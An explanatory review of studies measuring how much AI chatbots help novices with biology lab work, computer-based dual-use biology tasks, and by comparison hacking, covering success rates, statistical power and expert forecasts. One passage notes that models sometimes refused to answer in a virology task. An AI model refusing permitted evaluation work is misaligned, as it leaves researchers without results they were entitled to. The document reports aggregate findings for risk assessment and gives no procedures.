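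In the original count, 56 people with AI requested the right materials and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21% at the practical stage. But many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could have worked on their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

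Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 48 failed, including 31 who had a plan that couldn't work and 17 who failed later. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did (41%), about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work.

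Some of the bad plans came from the chatbots, which also handled poorly written questions badly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The chatbots' mistakes weaken the trial as evidence that novices can't act on good advice, because the novices often didn't get any in this task.

Novices also had little to compare the advice with, so they could miss errors that an experienced biologist might have rejected immediately. Their lack of skill therefore contributed to the failures even at the planning stage. Better models would reduce this handicap by making fewer mistakes for novices to catch.

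The internet group's success at growing cells is another reason to doubt that manual skill was the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the group did it without a mentor or a chatbot. The success rate was far lower for assembling DNA, which involved much more computer work. These results fit the view of Jia and colleagues that people can learn basic techniques fairly quickly.

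Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text. Participants who used the chatbots more were not clearly better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a picture to a chatbot.

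### Larger gains at the computer

The benefit looks much larger in *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, which involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, but were new to biology. They typically did one long task each, either with or without AI.

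After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by incorrect ones). The ratio of the percentages is somewhat smaller, at about 3.5. The benefit is large by either measure and unlikely to be due to chance.

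The gains varied widely between tasks. In one programming task, the average score rose from 17% to 78% with AI. In a long virology problem, people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone working on that problem had been given the most important research paper on the subject, so the novices may have needed little help from AI to find information. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

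Four of the eight problem sets had scores from experts working without AI. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them, including a virology test, where the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

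The best AI model working alone scored 49% on that molecular biology test, nearly twice as much as the novices who had models to help them. Models alone did better than assisted novices on most of the tests. The novices would often have scored higher if they had submitted a good model's answers, though they couldn't have known in advance which model would do best on which test. One exception was a set of very difficult questions, on which people with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found those questions published online.

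Novices therefore failed to get much of the information the models could provide. Some probably asked poor questions, and others may have rejected correct answers. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Checking is sensible, but a novice who can't tell which of two answers is correct may replace a good one with a bad one.

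People who deferred more to the models tended to get better scores. Deferring helps when the model is right more often than the user would be, but the false flaws in the reverse-engineering study showed that it is a poor general rule for a would-be hacker. An agent avoids some of the loss that occurs when novices don't follow correct advice, since it can act on its conclusions without first convincing a novice.

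The study's results are less likely to hold for other novices than for other questions, because the same ten participants did all the written work. If two or three of them were unusually good with chatbots, their average could be quite different from that of another ten novices.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study of ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never done laboratory biology. Five of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

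On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days' work, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who didn't have it. After two attempts, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had finished. A final test confirmed that three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group had produced the protein.

With so few people, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a first-attempt lead this large about one time in four. The final result was three successes against two, the narrowest lead possible with five. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success rates in both groups and may have hidden some of the benefit of AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with some uplift and do not claim to have measured the effect precisely.

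The observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version in the main study seemed to solve that problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The team recommends dividing a procedure into segments that every participant can attempt, even after failing an earlier one. Trials of hacking could do the same. A participant who couldn't break into a practice network could start the next segment with working access to it, so researchers would learn how much the advice helps with the late steps that few novices reach. They would still need to measure the completion rate for the whole attack separately, because it depends on one person getting through every step.

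### How similar the two gaps are

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the computer-based study with the large laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Hacking has a similar gap between answering questions about security and breaking into a network. In both fields, a beginner can get an explanation from a model but may still fail to carry out the task.

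Participants in the two biology studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models probably do not explain the larger gains on the computer tasks. But the tasks, participants and time available all differed.

The gap between the computer and laboratory results also looks smaller in percentage points than as a ratio. As a ratio, the benefit was about 3.5 at the computer and 1.4 in the laboratory. In percentage points, it was about 12 at the computer and averaged 5 over the five laboratory tasks, though the gain for growing cells was 14. If 55% of people complete a task without AI, a 3.5-fold improvement is impossible. The evidence still suggests a larger benefit at the computer.

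The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no sign of this skill-multiplying effect among people attempting to grow cells, but nearly all its participants were beginners, so it can't show whether a trained biologist would have gained more.

### Where the comparison breaks down

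A novice can follow a chatbot's hacking advice by copying a command and pasting it into a computer, but has to carry out a laboratory technique by hand. Advice may therefore get a novice further in hacking than in biology, even without an agent, if the command works on the target.

Feedback is also much faster in hacking than in laboratory work. A program that doesn't run usually fails within seconds, and the user can change it and run it again for almost nothing. In the laboratory trial, people who succeeded at growing cells typically needed three attempts with AI and four without it, spread over several weeks. Someone assembling DNA could wait up to a day to learn whether the result was correct. A novice in a laboratory gets far fewer chances to learn from mistakes, and each failure uses up materials.

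The biggest difference between hacking and laboratory work is that software can do the hacking itself. An AI agent could solve RAND's hacking challenges, whereas the chatbots in the laboratory trial could only tell people how to do the physical work. An agent could have chosen the pieces of DNA, but a person would still have had to join them.

Automated equipment is beginning to reduce that difference. *LabApprentice* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. A beginner would need access to similar equipment and would need to know how to prepare it. Hacking tools spread more easily because a copy costs nothing and runs on an ordinary computer.

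Some differences make hacking harder. A laboratory novice can repeat the same procedure the next day under much the same conditions, but a defender may notice a hacker and block the hacker's access. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up the facilities. Real success rates could therefore be lower than the trial suggests.

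These differences make the laboratory result a poor guide to AI agents in hacking. It is more relevant to chatbot advice, because participants in both fields had to judge the advice and carry out the steps themselves.

### Old models and very few successes

The trial has serious limits even as evidence about advice. According to METR, four new leading models appeared while it was running. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end, so most of the work relied on older models. The results were already six months out of date when they were published in February 2026.

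The low completion rates are at least as important, because they made an effect harder to detect. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, about four times as many as this one, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

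The result is still good evidence against the very large gains that some people expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records made before the result came out. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, so part of the surprise was that the work was harder than they expected.

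After learning the result, most of the forecasters lowered their expectations for later models. The median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because they came before the analysis of the transcripts, which suggests that newer models could help more.

METR also suggests that the trial may have understated what the 2025 models could do, because participants can be slow to learn how to use AI and other people may take months to build useful tools around a model. It recommends running large trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model to a future trial would be fairly cheap.
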